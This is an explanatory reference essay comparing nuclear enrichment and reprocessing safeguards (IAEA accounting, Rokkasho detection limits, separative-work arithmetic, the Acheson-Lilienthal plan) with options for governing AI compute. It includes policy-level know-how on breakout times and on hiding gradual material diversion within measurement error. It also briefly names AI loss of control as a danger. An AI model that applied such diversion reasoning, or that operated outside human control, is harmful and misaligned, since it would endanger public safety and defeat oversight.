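# Separating the Dangerous Step: Nuclear Enrichment and Reprocessing Compared with AI Compute

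## What would it mean to isolate the dangerous step of a technology?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the international effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons while leaving them free to use nuclear power. It focuses on two industrial steps. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Either step can produce the material for a bomb, and most countries with power reactors do neither.

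Artificial intelligence raises a related problem, because the same technology that serves ordinary customers could also help someone do enormous harm. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Such an agency would need something definite to inspect, so the proposal depends on whether AI also has a step that governments could restrict or monitor while leaving the rest of the industry alone.

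A country can run reactors for decades on imported fuel and never build an enrichment plant. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point to American nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which depend on this separation. AI is harder to divide this way because the same data centre can both train models and run them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1, a supercomputer near Memphis with more than 220,000 graphics chips. Musk's SpaceX later bought xAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to let a competitor, Anthropic, use the machine to run its chatbot Claude, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). The owner, SpaceXAI, advertises the same machine for training new models.

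### From ore to spent fuel

The nuclear fuel cycle starts with mining ore that may contain as little as 0.1 per cent uranium, so a mill crushes the ore, leaches out the uranium and dries the result into yellowcake, a concentrate that is more than 80 per cent uranium. According to the *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, a large reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity needs about 200 tonnes of yellowcake a year.

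Most reactors cannot use this uranium directly, because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. First, a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas. An enrichment plant then feeds the gas through thousands of centrifuges, which are tubes spinning at very high speed. Uranium-238 is about 1 per cent heavier, so it drifts towards the wall and leaves the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore link many centrifuges in sequence until the product reaches the 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235 that reactors need. The same kind of machine can also make weapons-grade uranium, which is above 90 per cent uranium-235.

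The amounts of uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant must balance. To make a year's fuel for a large reactor, enriched to 4.5 per cent uranium-235, a plant takes in 211 tonnes of natural uranium containing about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235. About 24 tonnes of enriched uranium come out, containing 1.1 tonnes of the isotope, and the other 0.4 tonnes leaves in the depleted uranium, known as tails. If the amounts do not balance, either a measurement is wrong or some uranium has gone elsewhere.

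A fabrication plant then presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal rods. Inside the reactor, the uranium-235 atoms split, and the heat makes steam that turns a turbine. Some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, about half of which also splits and adds to the heat. After 18 to 36 months the operator moves the spent fuel into water, which cools it and blocks radiation. The spent fuel is roughly 96 per cent uranium, 3 per cent waste and 1 per cent plutonium. A large reactor discharges up to about 280 kilograms of plutonium and similar heavy elements a year, and a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. But nobody can make a weapon from the plutonium while it remains in the spent fuel.

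Reprocessing extracts the plutonium from spent fuel. Workers cut up the fuel rods by remote control, dissolve them in acid, and separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste. The IAEA brochure *The nuclear fuel cycle* describes the civilian reason for doing this, which is to mix the plutonium with uranium to make mixed oxide fuel for reactors. Many countries store their spent fuel instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the fuel cycle notes that mining more uranium is cheaper and easier than recovering it by reprocessing. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no one in the United States currently reprocesses spent fuel commercially.

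### From chips to a running model

The AI chain begins with specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Companies install the chips in data centres and wire them together so thousands can work on one problem.

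Engineers measure that work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H800 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If 100,000 of these chips averaged a quarter of their peak, they would reach the order's threshold in six to seven weeks.

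Before a developer commits to a run of that size, its researchers train small models, test ideas at several scales, and use existing models to write synthetic training data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of the research budget goes to this work. They compared spending figures from the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, with the estimated cost of training the models each had released. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI. Final training runs took about 10 per cent of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments.

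The final training run usually has two stages. In pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons influence one another. Post-training continues adjusting the weights, using more selective data, such as examples from radiology, or rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when models are run, and less from making models larger.

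Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but chatbots give an enormous number of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) concluded that inference already used most AI compute.

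Developers also use inference to train models. In distillation, they train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In reward-based post-training, the model has to produce many trial answers, so much of that training consists of inference.

Each step in the nuclear chain has its own machinery, so a reactor cannot enrich uranium. In AI, everything from early experiments to chatbot replies can run on the same chips, and an operator switches between jobs by loading different software. Data-centre builders want this flexibility. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an announcement of a site near Atlanta, describes a design well suited to training frontier models but "also built with fungibility in mind", so that the company can move different jobs around its network as demand changes. A technical note by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*,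 describes switching jobs daily. DeepSeek's chips serve users during the busy daytime hours, and at night the company moves some of them to research and training. SemiAnalysis adds that DeepSeek shares chips with its parent, an investment fund, which also uses them for trading.

### What counts as dangerous

In the nuclear case the danger is a bomb. The AI debate covers several dangers, and "strategically dangerous" here means four of them.

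One danger of AI is that it could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A second danger is cyberattack. The same report cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and says that criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. A third is decisive military advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer deter or resist the state that held it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board fears an arms race over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because major powers increasingly treat it as a national security priority. The last is loss of control, in which AI systems operate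 outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

These dangers can come from different parts of the chain. A specialised biological model can be far smaller than a general one, so the 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A military advantage might depend less on one big training run than on how many copies of a model a state can run at once. Loss of control could begin inside a laboratory, before any customer has seen the model. Isolating the step that creates one danger may therefore miss the others.

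### Setting a step apart, and telling its uses apart

The question of whether a dangerous step is separable may mean either of two things. One is whether governments can confine the step to a few places under special rules while the rest of the industry operates without it. The other is whether an observer inside the plant can tell civilian use from dangerous use.

Governments can isolate enrichment fairly well, because a customer needs the fuel but not the enrichment plant. It is harder to tell civilian from military enrichment, because much the same machines produce 4.5 per cent uranium for a power station and 90 per cent uranium for a warhead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses that no step of the fuel cycle is inherently evidence of an intent to build weapons. An inspector has to measure how enriched the gas is and how much of it there is.

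Isolating a dangerous step can mean that most operators can do without it, or that it has no peaceful purpose. Klyman and Piliero argue that reactors can operate without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, and that neither process has a peaceful purpose. They are right that most operators can do without them, but reprocessing does have a peaceful use in making mixed oxide fuel, whether or not that is economical. Even if reprocessing plants are few and easy to list, an observer may still be unsure what the plutonium is for.

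Klyman and Piliero write that no narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, since the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Their argument is about telling uses apart, so governments might still be able to isolate some part of AI development, for instance if only a handful of sites in the world could carry out the largest training runs.

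Which meaning applies affects what governments can do. If they can separate the step from the rest of the technology, they can confine it to a few countries, supply its product to most others, and ask those countries not to build their own plants. If observers can tell the step's civilian uses from its dangerous ones, governments can let it spread and send inspectors. Enrichment allows some of both approaches. Where neither is possible, a rule on the step also restricts every civilian user, and governments may have to restrict something else instead.

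Knowing what kind of computing a developer is doing would not be enough to isolate the dangerous step. The UN board thinks outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, how a developer divides its compute between training and inference. That would be useful, but a confirmed training run might still be producing an office assistant, a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, or one model that does both.

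### Five tests

The checklist below is original to this reference, and no treaty or agency uses it. It divides the idea of a separable step into five requirements, each with a nuclear example.

1. The danger must depend on the step: a state that wants to make its own bomb material has to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because neither natural uranium nor fuel straight from a reactor will do.
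2. Most civilian users must be able to do without it: a power company can buy enriched fuel abroad and store what it has burned, and some Canadian and Indian reactors run on uranium that nobody has enriched at all.
3. Outsiders must be able to see it, which means finding the site and measuring what happens there: an inspector at a declared enrichment plant can weigh the uranium going in and coming out and take samples of it.
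4. They must be able to detect misuse in time to respond: if a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from what it already has, is three months, inspectors who come every month can raise the alarm first, and if it is a week they may be too late.
5. The other four answers must hold as the technology improves: enrichment stayed necessary when plants went from pumping gas through membranes to spinning it in centrifuges, but it became harder to find, because centrifuge plants are smaller and use far less electricity.

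Even enrichment, then, passes the fifth test only in part. Some failures also matter more than others. If the danger does not depend on a step, restricting that step burdens civilian users without protecting anyone. Poor visibility is less serious, since better instruments or wider access for inspectors can sometimes fix it. In AI, the candidates for such a step are the chips, the very large training runs, the jobs a data centre runs, chips that could run models but not train them, automated AI research, and the finished model.

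## Why could safeguards be built around enrichment and reprocessing?

Enrichment and reprocessing form a bottleneck because a bomb needs either highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235, by the IAEA's definition) or separated plutonium. The IAEA can therefore concentrate its safeguards (measurements, records, seals, cameras and inspections) on a small number of plants.

The IAEA has written that a reprocessing or enrichment plant represents "a significant jump in the useability of material for weapons purposes", but only when the operator runs the plant in certain ways. For instance, an enrichment plant set up to make reactor fuel does not produce material that would explode.

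There are ways around the bottleneck, but they all depend on one of these two kinds of plant. Reactors can turn thorium into uranium-233, a third bomb material, but chemists still have to separate it from the spent fuel. Factories that make mixed oxide fuel hold large amounts of plutonium, and *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) counts them as a third kind of high-risk plant. Fresh mixed oxide fuel is not highly radioactive, so extracting its plutonium is much easier than reprocessing spent fuel. A country that imports this fuel, or a thief who steals it, gets plutonium without having to reprocess anything.

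### Buying fuel instead of making it

About 30 countries generate electricity from nuclear reactors, but far fewer make their own fuel from start to finish. Kuperman and colleagues counted 18 civilian enrichment plants operating in 2012 and three more planned, across 11 countries. Reprocessing was rarer, with five commercial plants running. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, listed six states with civilian reprocessing programmes, of which only Japan had no nuclear weapons. Both counts are old. Britain has since stopped reprocessing, and Japan's large plant at Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

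The other countries buy enriched fuel under commercial contracts. The market has generally worked well, but buyers have to trust suppliers not to cut them off for political reasons. Iran had reason to doubt this. After its 1979 revolution, Germany stopped building the reactor at Bushehr and the United States stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

Fuel banks are meant to remove the worry that politics will interrupt a country's fuel supply. They are reserves of low-enriched uranium, below 20 per cent uranium-235, that a country can draw on if this happens. Russia has kept one at Angarsk in Siberia since December 2010. The IAEA owns another in Kazakhstan, where it opened the storage building in August 2017. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency from 1997 to 2009, argued that countries with a reliable supply at market prices would have no need for their own enrichment plants.

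Many of the countries that fuel banks were meant to reassure were unenthusiastic about them. Some thought the proposals served the commercial interests of the nuclear-armed states, and some feared that accepting the fuel would mean giving up enrichment for good. ElBaradei himself said that no state should have to surrender its treaty rights over any part of the fuel cycle. A fuel bank makes an enrichment plant less necessary but does not stop a country from building one. Countries need no similar backup for reprocessing, because utilities can store their spent fuel.

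### Keeping the books

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. By contrast, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States volunteer selected facilities for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspectors only at particular sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

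The state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and submits the design of each plant before any material arrives. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the design. The IAEA then divides the plant into zones called material balance areas, where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays.

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator measures all the material in the zone and inspectors check the result. They then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

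material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 980. It should have 220 kilograms left. If the operator finds only 217, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. This accounting works because only nuclear reactions create or destroy uranium and plutonium, and physicists can calculate those changes. A computer, by contrast, leaves no material to weigh after a calculation.

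At a power reactor, the difference between the nuclear material on record and the material inspectors find should be exactly zero. The fuel comes in sealed assemblies, so inspectors can mostly count them (Bulaevskaya and Bernstein, 2010, *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution*). They also put seals on the reactor and check the spent fuel in its pond for the light that radioactive fuel gives off in water. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle gas, liquid and powder, which have to be weighed and sampled. Every measurement has some error, and some material sticks inside the pipes. A small imbalance is therefore normal, and inspectors have to decide whether it is too large to be an accident.

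An operator who wanted to steal material could try to hide the theft in two ways. One is to falsify the records so that a drum appears to contain more than it does. Inspectors can catch this by measuring a random selection of drums themselves. The other is to keep accurate records but take so little that the loss looks like measurement error. Material accounting can detect this only if the measurements become more precise.

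Seals and cameras fill some of the gaps between inspections. A seal on a tank shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera over a storage pond records any movement of fuel. Kuperman and colleagues point out that seals and cameras cannot cover an entire reprocessing plant because it has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA measures serious losses in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It includes material that would be wasted during manufacture, so it is more than the bomb itself would contain. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state had already built and tested the workshops. The table combines these figures, from the IAEA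 safeguards glossary, with the detection goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
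| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the inspectors' deadline is about as long as the slowest estimate of the time a state would need. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the deadline is one month, which is longer than the slowest estimate. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the metal parts before the month was up, even if the inspectors met their goal. The one-month deadline applies only to a sudden removal; if material is removed gradually, the goal is to detect it within a year of when the removal starts.

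### Looking for what nobody declared

Accounting can only cover material the inspectors know about. An operator could bring undeclared uranium into a declared enrichment plant, or enrich uranium there to a higher level than it reports. Inspectors therefore visit the centrifuge halls at short notice in plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less. They look for changes in the equipment, measure radiation and take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Laboratories can detect extremely small traces of uranium on the cloth and measure how enriched it is. If they found a trace of 60 per cent uranium from one of these plants, the operator would have to explain it.

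A state could also build a whole plant in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement adopted in 1997 that each state signs separately. The state must report more of its activities, including research, uranium mining and trade in nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries.

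What the agency can conclude depends on this access. In the early 2020s it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries, according to the Japanese disarmament project Hiroshima for Peace. In another 60 it was still checking for anything undeclared. In 45 countries with no protocol, it could confirm only that the declared material was in peaceful use. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol could not ensure the discovery of every hidden site.

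Accounting still makes hidden plants harder to use, because a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and a secret reprocessing plant needs spent fuel. If the state takes either material from declared stocks, the accounts may show a loss. Otherwise, it has to hide a mine or a reactor as well.

### Where the accounting strains

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is the hardest case the IAEA has had to safeguard. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium, since spent fuel is roughly 1 per cent plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when a reprocessing plant closes its plutonium balance. For a year's throughput at Rokkasho, that would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

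The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, the alarm should then go off only when the apparent loss exceeds 1.65 times the uncertainty, which is 132 kilograms. But if exactly 132 kilograms were missing, errors would push the measured loss below the threshold half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the real loss has to be another 1.65 times the uncertainty higher. This gives the formula that the IAEA once used:

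detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × annual throughput

For a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the detectable loss is about 263 kilograms. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho in 1990, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. Both figures are more than 30 significant quantities. Smaller losses are less likely to trigger the alarm. If one significant quantity, 8 kilograms, were missing, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing.

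Smaller plants have had the same trouble. In January 2003, Japan admitted that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had, over its lifetime, measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than reactor operators estimated they had sent. Officials later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay. At a fuel factory on the same site, 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994, mostly because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator spent about $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the figure to under 10 kilograms. Nobody showed that plutonium had been stolen in either case, but for years it was impossible to rule out theft from the accounts alone.

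Inspectors say they never meant to rely on accounting alone. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a US government-funded account of the work at Rokkasho, concede that everyone knew the measurements could not detect the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA therefore added ways to check that the plant was running as declared. The site has about 70 surveillance cameras and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems. Radiation detectors in the unloading canals show whether spent fuel is moving in or out. Other detectors count neutrons from the metal casings left after the fuel has dissolved, so inspectors can estimate how much plutonium is still stuck to them. An operator who took plutonium out would have to evade several of these systems at once, as well as the accounting.

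The IAEA also introduced near-real-time accounting, in which the operator keeps an almost current record of the material in each part of the plant and closes the balance much more often. At Rokkasho, inspectors planned to check the inventory about every ten days. Shorter periods help because less plutonium passes through in each one. Averaged over the year, about 150 kilograms would pass through in a week. The same formula then gives a detectable loss of about 5 kilograms, below the 8-kilogram target.

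In practice the gain from frequent balances is smaller. Emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate much of what is inside while the plant is running, which adds errors. Frequent balances are also better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who took 150 grams a week would have about 8 kilograms after a year, and no single week would look suspicious. Adding up the weeks reduces the effect of random errors, but not the error from a scale or tank gauge that always reads slightly high.

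Lyman cites a worrying case at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, whose operator said in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational. In 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe had been leaking for months. The escaped liquid contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities. The accounting staff were the first to notice something wrong, but only after eight months. Lyman also doubts that Rokkasho's system would work in a hostile country, because its designers said the most important factor in its success was full cooperation from Japan and the operator.

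Uranium is easier to account for at enrichment plants, where the IAEA expects an uncertainty of only 0.2 per cent. A large reactor's yearly fuel starts as natural uranium containing about 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235, so the uncertainty is about 3 kilograms per reactor. A plant would have to supply 25 such reactors before the uncertainty reached 75 kilograms, one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Anyone who took that uranium would still have to enrich it further. The greater risk is that the state uses the centrifuges to make bomb material, which may not be detected by counting only kilograms of uranium.

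### The two steps against the five tests

Enrichment and reprocessing pass the first test, whether the danger depends on the step, only when taken together. A state can make a bomb from either enriched uranium or plutonium separated by reprocessing, so safeguards on only one step would leave the other route open.

Reprocessing does better than enrichment on the second test, whether most civilian users can do without the step. Delays at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant have not stopped Japan from running reactors. Most reactors do need enriched fuel, however, so most countries can do without their own enrichment plant only while the countries that have one keep selling.

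Inspectors can observe both steps at declared sites, although they see less inside a reprocessing plant. Secret reprocessing plants are easier to detect than secret enrichment plants, because centrifuges can fit in an ordinary-looking building, while reprocessing requires remote handling of intensely radioactive fuel and releases radioactive gas. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) reported a warning from Greenpeace Japan that Rokkasho would become the world's largest source of one such gas, krypton-85. Greenpeace was objecting to the pollution, but because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, it can also reveal a secret plant.

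Safeguards on both steps are weakest at timely detection. Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, argues that safeguards can guard only against secret diversion, and that a state could openly seize the material in its own plants and make weapons quickly. It would need only weeks with separated plutonium and longer with a centrifuge plant, though less time than the gap between 5 and 90 per cent enrichment suggests. Jones concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not have these plants. The argument is strong for large reprocessing plants, where accounting cannot reveal the loss of a single bomb's worth of material, but weaker for enrichment plants that stay at 5 per cent, where inspectors have better measurements and more time.

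The fifth test is whether all this holds as the technology improves. For reprocessing, the problem has been scale. The IAEA has kept the 1 per cent standard it set in the 1970s, so the uncertainty in kilograms grows with throughput. A German plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, separated about 300 kilograms of plutonium a year, so 1 per cent was 3 kilograms, less than half a significant quantity. The Tokai plant could handle 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about a tonne of plutonium, so its uncertainty was about 10 kilograms. Rokkasho's would be 80 kilograms. An early NRC study found that a plant separating 1,500 kilograms a year could meet the detection goals if it was designed with inspection in mind. Plants separating 8 to 10 tonnes a year would need additional measures, so Rokkasho has to rely on cameras, monitors and more frequent balances as well.

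## How sharp was the line between civilian and weapons work in nuclear energy?

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel does about three quarters of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, even though reactor fuel is under 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium is above 90 per cent. The work consists of removing uranium-238, and most of the uranium-238 is removed early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel at 4.5 per cent has 21, so about 85 per cent of the uranium-238 has already been removed. Weapons-grade uranium has one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235.

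### Counting the work

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. The unit does not count energy. It measures how thoroughly a plant has sorted a quantity of uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the standard formula:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

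P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V, the value function, is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium gets purer in either one. The separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed.

Suppose a plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its tails. To make 1 kilogram at 4.5 per cent, it needs 10.22 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 9.22 kilograms of tails. V is 2.78 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed:

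2.78 + (9.22 × 5.77) − (10.22 × 4.87) ≈ 6.2 units

The same sum for 1 kilogram at 90 per cent gives 193 units of work and 218 kilograms of natural uranium. That is about thirty times as much work per kilogram as for reactor-grade uranium, but it takes many kilograms of reactor-grade uranium to make one of weapons-grade. The table shows the work at each step, assuming the operator returns the leftovers of the second step to the plant as natural uranium.

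| Starting material | Work to make 1 kg of it | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0 | 218 kg | 0% | 193 units |
| 4.5% uranium-235 | 6.2 units | 23.6 kg | 76% | 46 units |
| 20% | 38 units | 4.6 kg | 92% | 16 units |
| 60% | 125 units | 1.5 kg | 98% | 4 units |

If the operator instead leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, the share of the enrichment work already done at 4.5 per cent falls to 69 per cent.

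The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Producing that much takes about 5,400 separative work units starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,300 starting from 650 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium.

Fuelling a power station takes far more enrichment work than making the material for a bomb. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a year's fuel for a large reactor takes about 140,000 units of this work. Teaching slides from the World Nuclear University (2025) give 120,000 for fuel enriched to 3.75 per cent. At the higher figure, a plant that fuels one reactor does enough work in a year to produce 26 significant quantities from natural uranium, or one every two weeks. Starting from its own reactor-grade product,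 it could produce one in a little over three days.

A real plant would be slower, because its owner has connected the centrifuges to make reactor fuel. How much slower depends on the machines. Each stage of centrifuges multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by between 1.2 and 1.5. Going from natural to weapons-grade uranium requires multiplying the ratio about 1,250 times, which takes 39 stages at 1.2. The older diffusion process, which pumped the gas through membranes, multiplied the ratio by at most 1.004 per stage and so needed nearly 1,800 stages.

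Each centrifuge also holds only a few grams of gas, so an operator can flush a stage in under an hour. Wood and colleagues conclude that the operator of a fuel plant could feed the plant's product back through the same machines and start getting highly enriched uranium within days. Reconnecting the machines into a longer chain takes more time at first but wastes less of the enrichment work.

A small part of a commercial enrichment plant could produce enough material for nuclear weapons. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser considered a plant with a capacity of 4 million separative work units a year. They calculated that if its owner reconfigured one eighth of the plant, that part could produce 17 significant quantities a month.

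Even a country that buys its reactor fuel has a shorter path to weapons-grade uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) in Washington warned in 2004 that a state could take fresh fuel rods, crush the pellets and turn the uranium back into gas. With an enrichment plant, perhaps a secret one, it could then enrich the gas to weapons grade with a fifth of the usual effort, close to the quarter in the table.

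### The line drawn in 1946

American officials knew from the start that civilian and military nuclear work overlapped. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how governments might control atomic energy. The committee appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was a member. The board set out its plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

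The board unanimously rejected any ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone. Peaceful and military development were "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course, so a nation doing only peaceful work could later switch to making weapons. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, and a single diffusion plant would need 300 of them. The board doubted that good scientists would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". It also expected inspectors to fall behind the technology, so they would not know to look for new kinds of factory.

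*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. This made the board hopeful about control, which it thought would have been vastly harder if clay or iron could also sustain a chain reaction.

The board then classed nuclear work as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations". The three problems were getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. Work with quantities too small to matter for a bomb could be safe.

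| Safe for nations and companies | Dangerous, so only for an international authority |
|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Running small research reactors on "denatured" material, which is unsuitable for bombs | Enriching uranium |
| Running power reactors on denatured material, with some supervision | Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it |
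| | Research on atomic explosives |

The safe power reactors would need fuel made in dangerous reactors, which would also produce a great deal of power themselves. The board estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor. Atomic power would therefore fall on both sides of the line, and about half of it would have to be an international monopoly.

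The line is in a different place today. Companies mine uranium commercially, and nations run reactors that the board would not have allowed them to run. The power reactor that the board considered safe contained no uranium or thorium that could be turned into new bomb material. The typical reactor today runs on fuel that is more than 95 per cent uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants and license the safe ones. Its staff would inspect mostly in the course of other work, such as advising a laboratory on its reactor. The main advantage, according to the report, was that nobody would have to judge motives. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.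 It is also much easier to discover an unlawful plant than unlawful activity at a lawful one.

The Authority, which governments never created, would also have done its own research on explosives to learn of new dangers first. The board warned that the line "will not stay fixed" and expected to redraw it as knowledge grew.

### Spoiling the material

Denaturing means mixing in an isotope that spoils the material for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor. The added isotope has the same chemical properties as the original, so ordinary chemistry can't remove it. Removing it would take an isotope separation plant of the same general kind as an enrichment plant. The board thought that if a state seized the denatured material in one power reactor, it might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

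The spoiling isotope for uranium-235 is uranium-238, so low-enriched reactor fuel is denatured uranium. For plutonium-239 it is plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 stays in a reactor and absorbs a neutron without splitting. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons spontaneously, and these can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed its core, which makes the explosion smaller.

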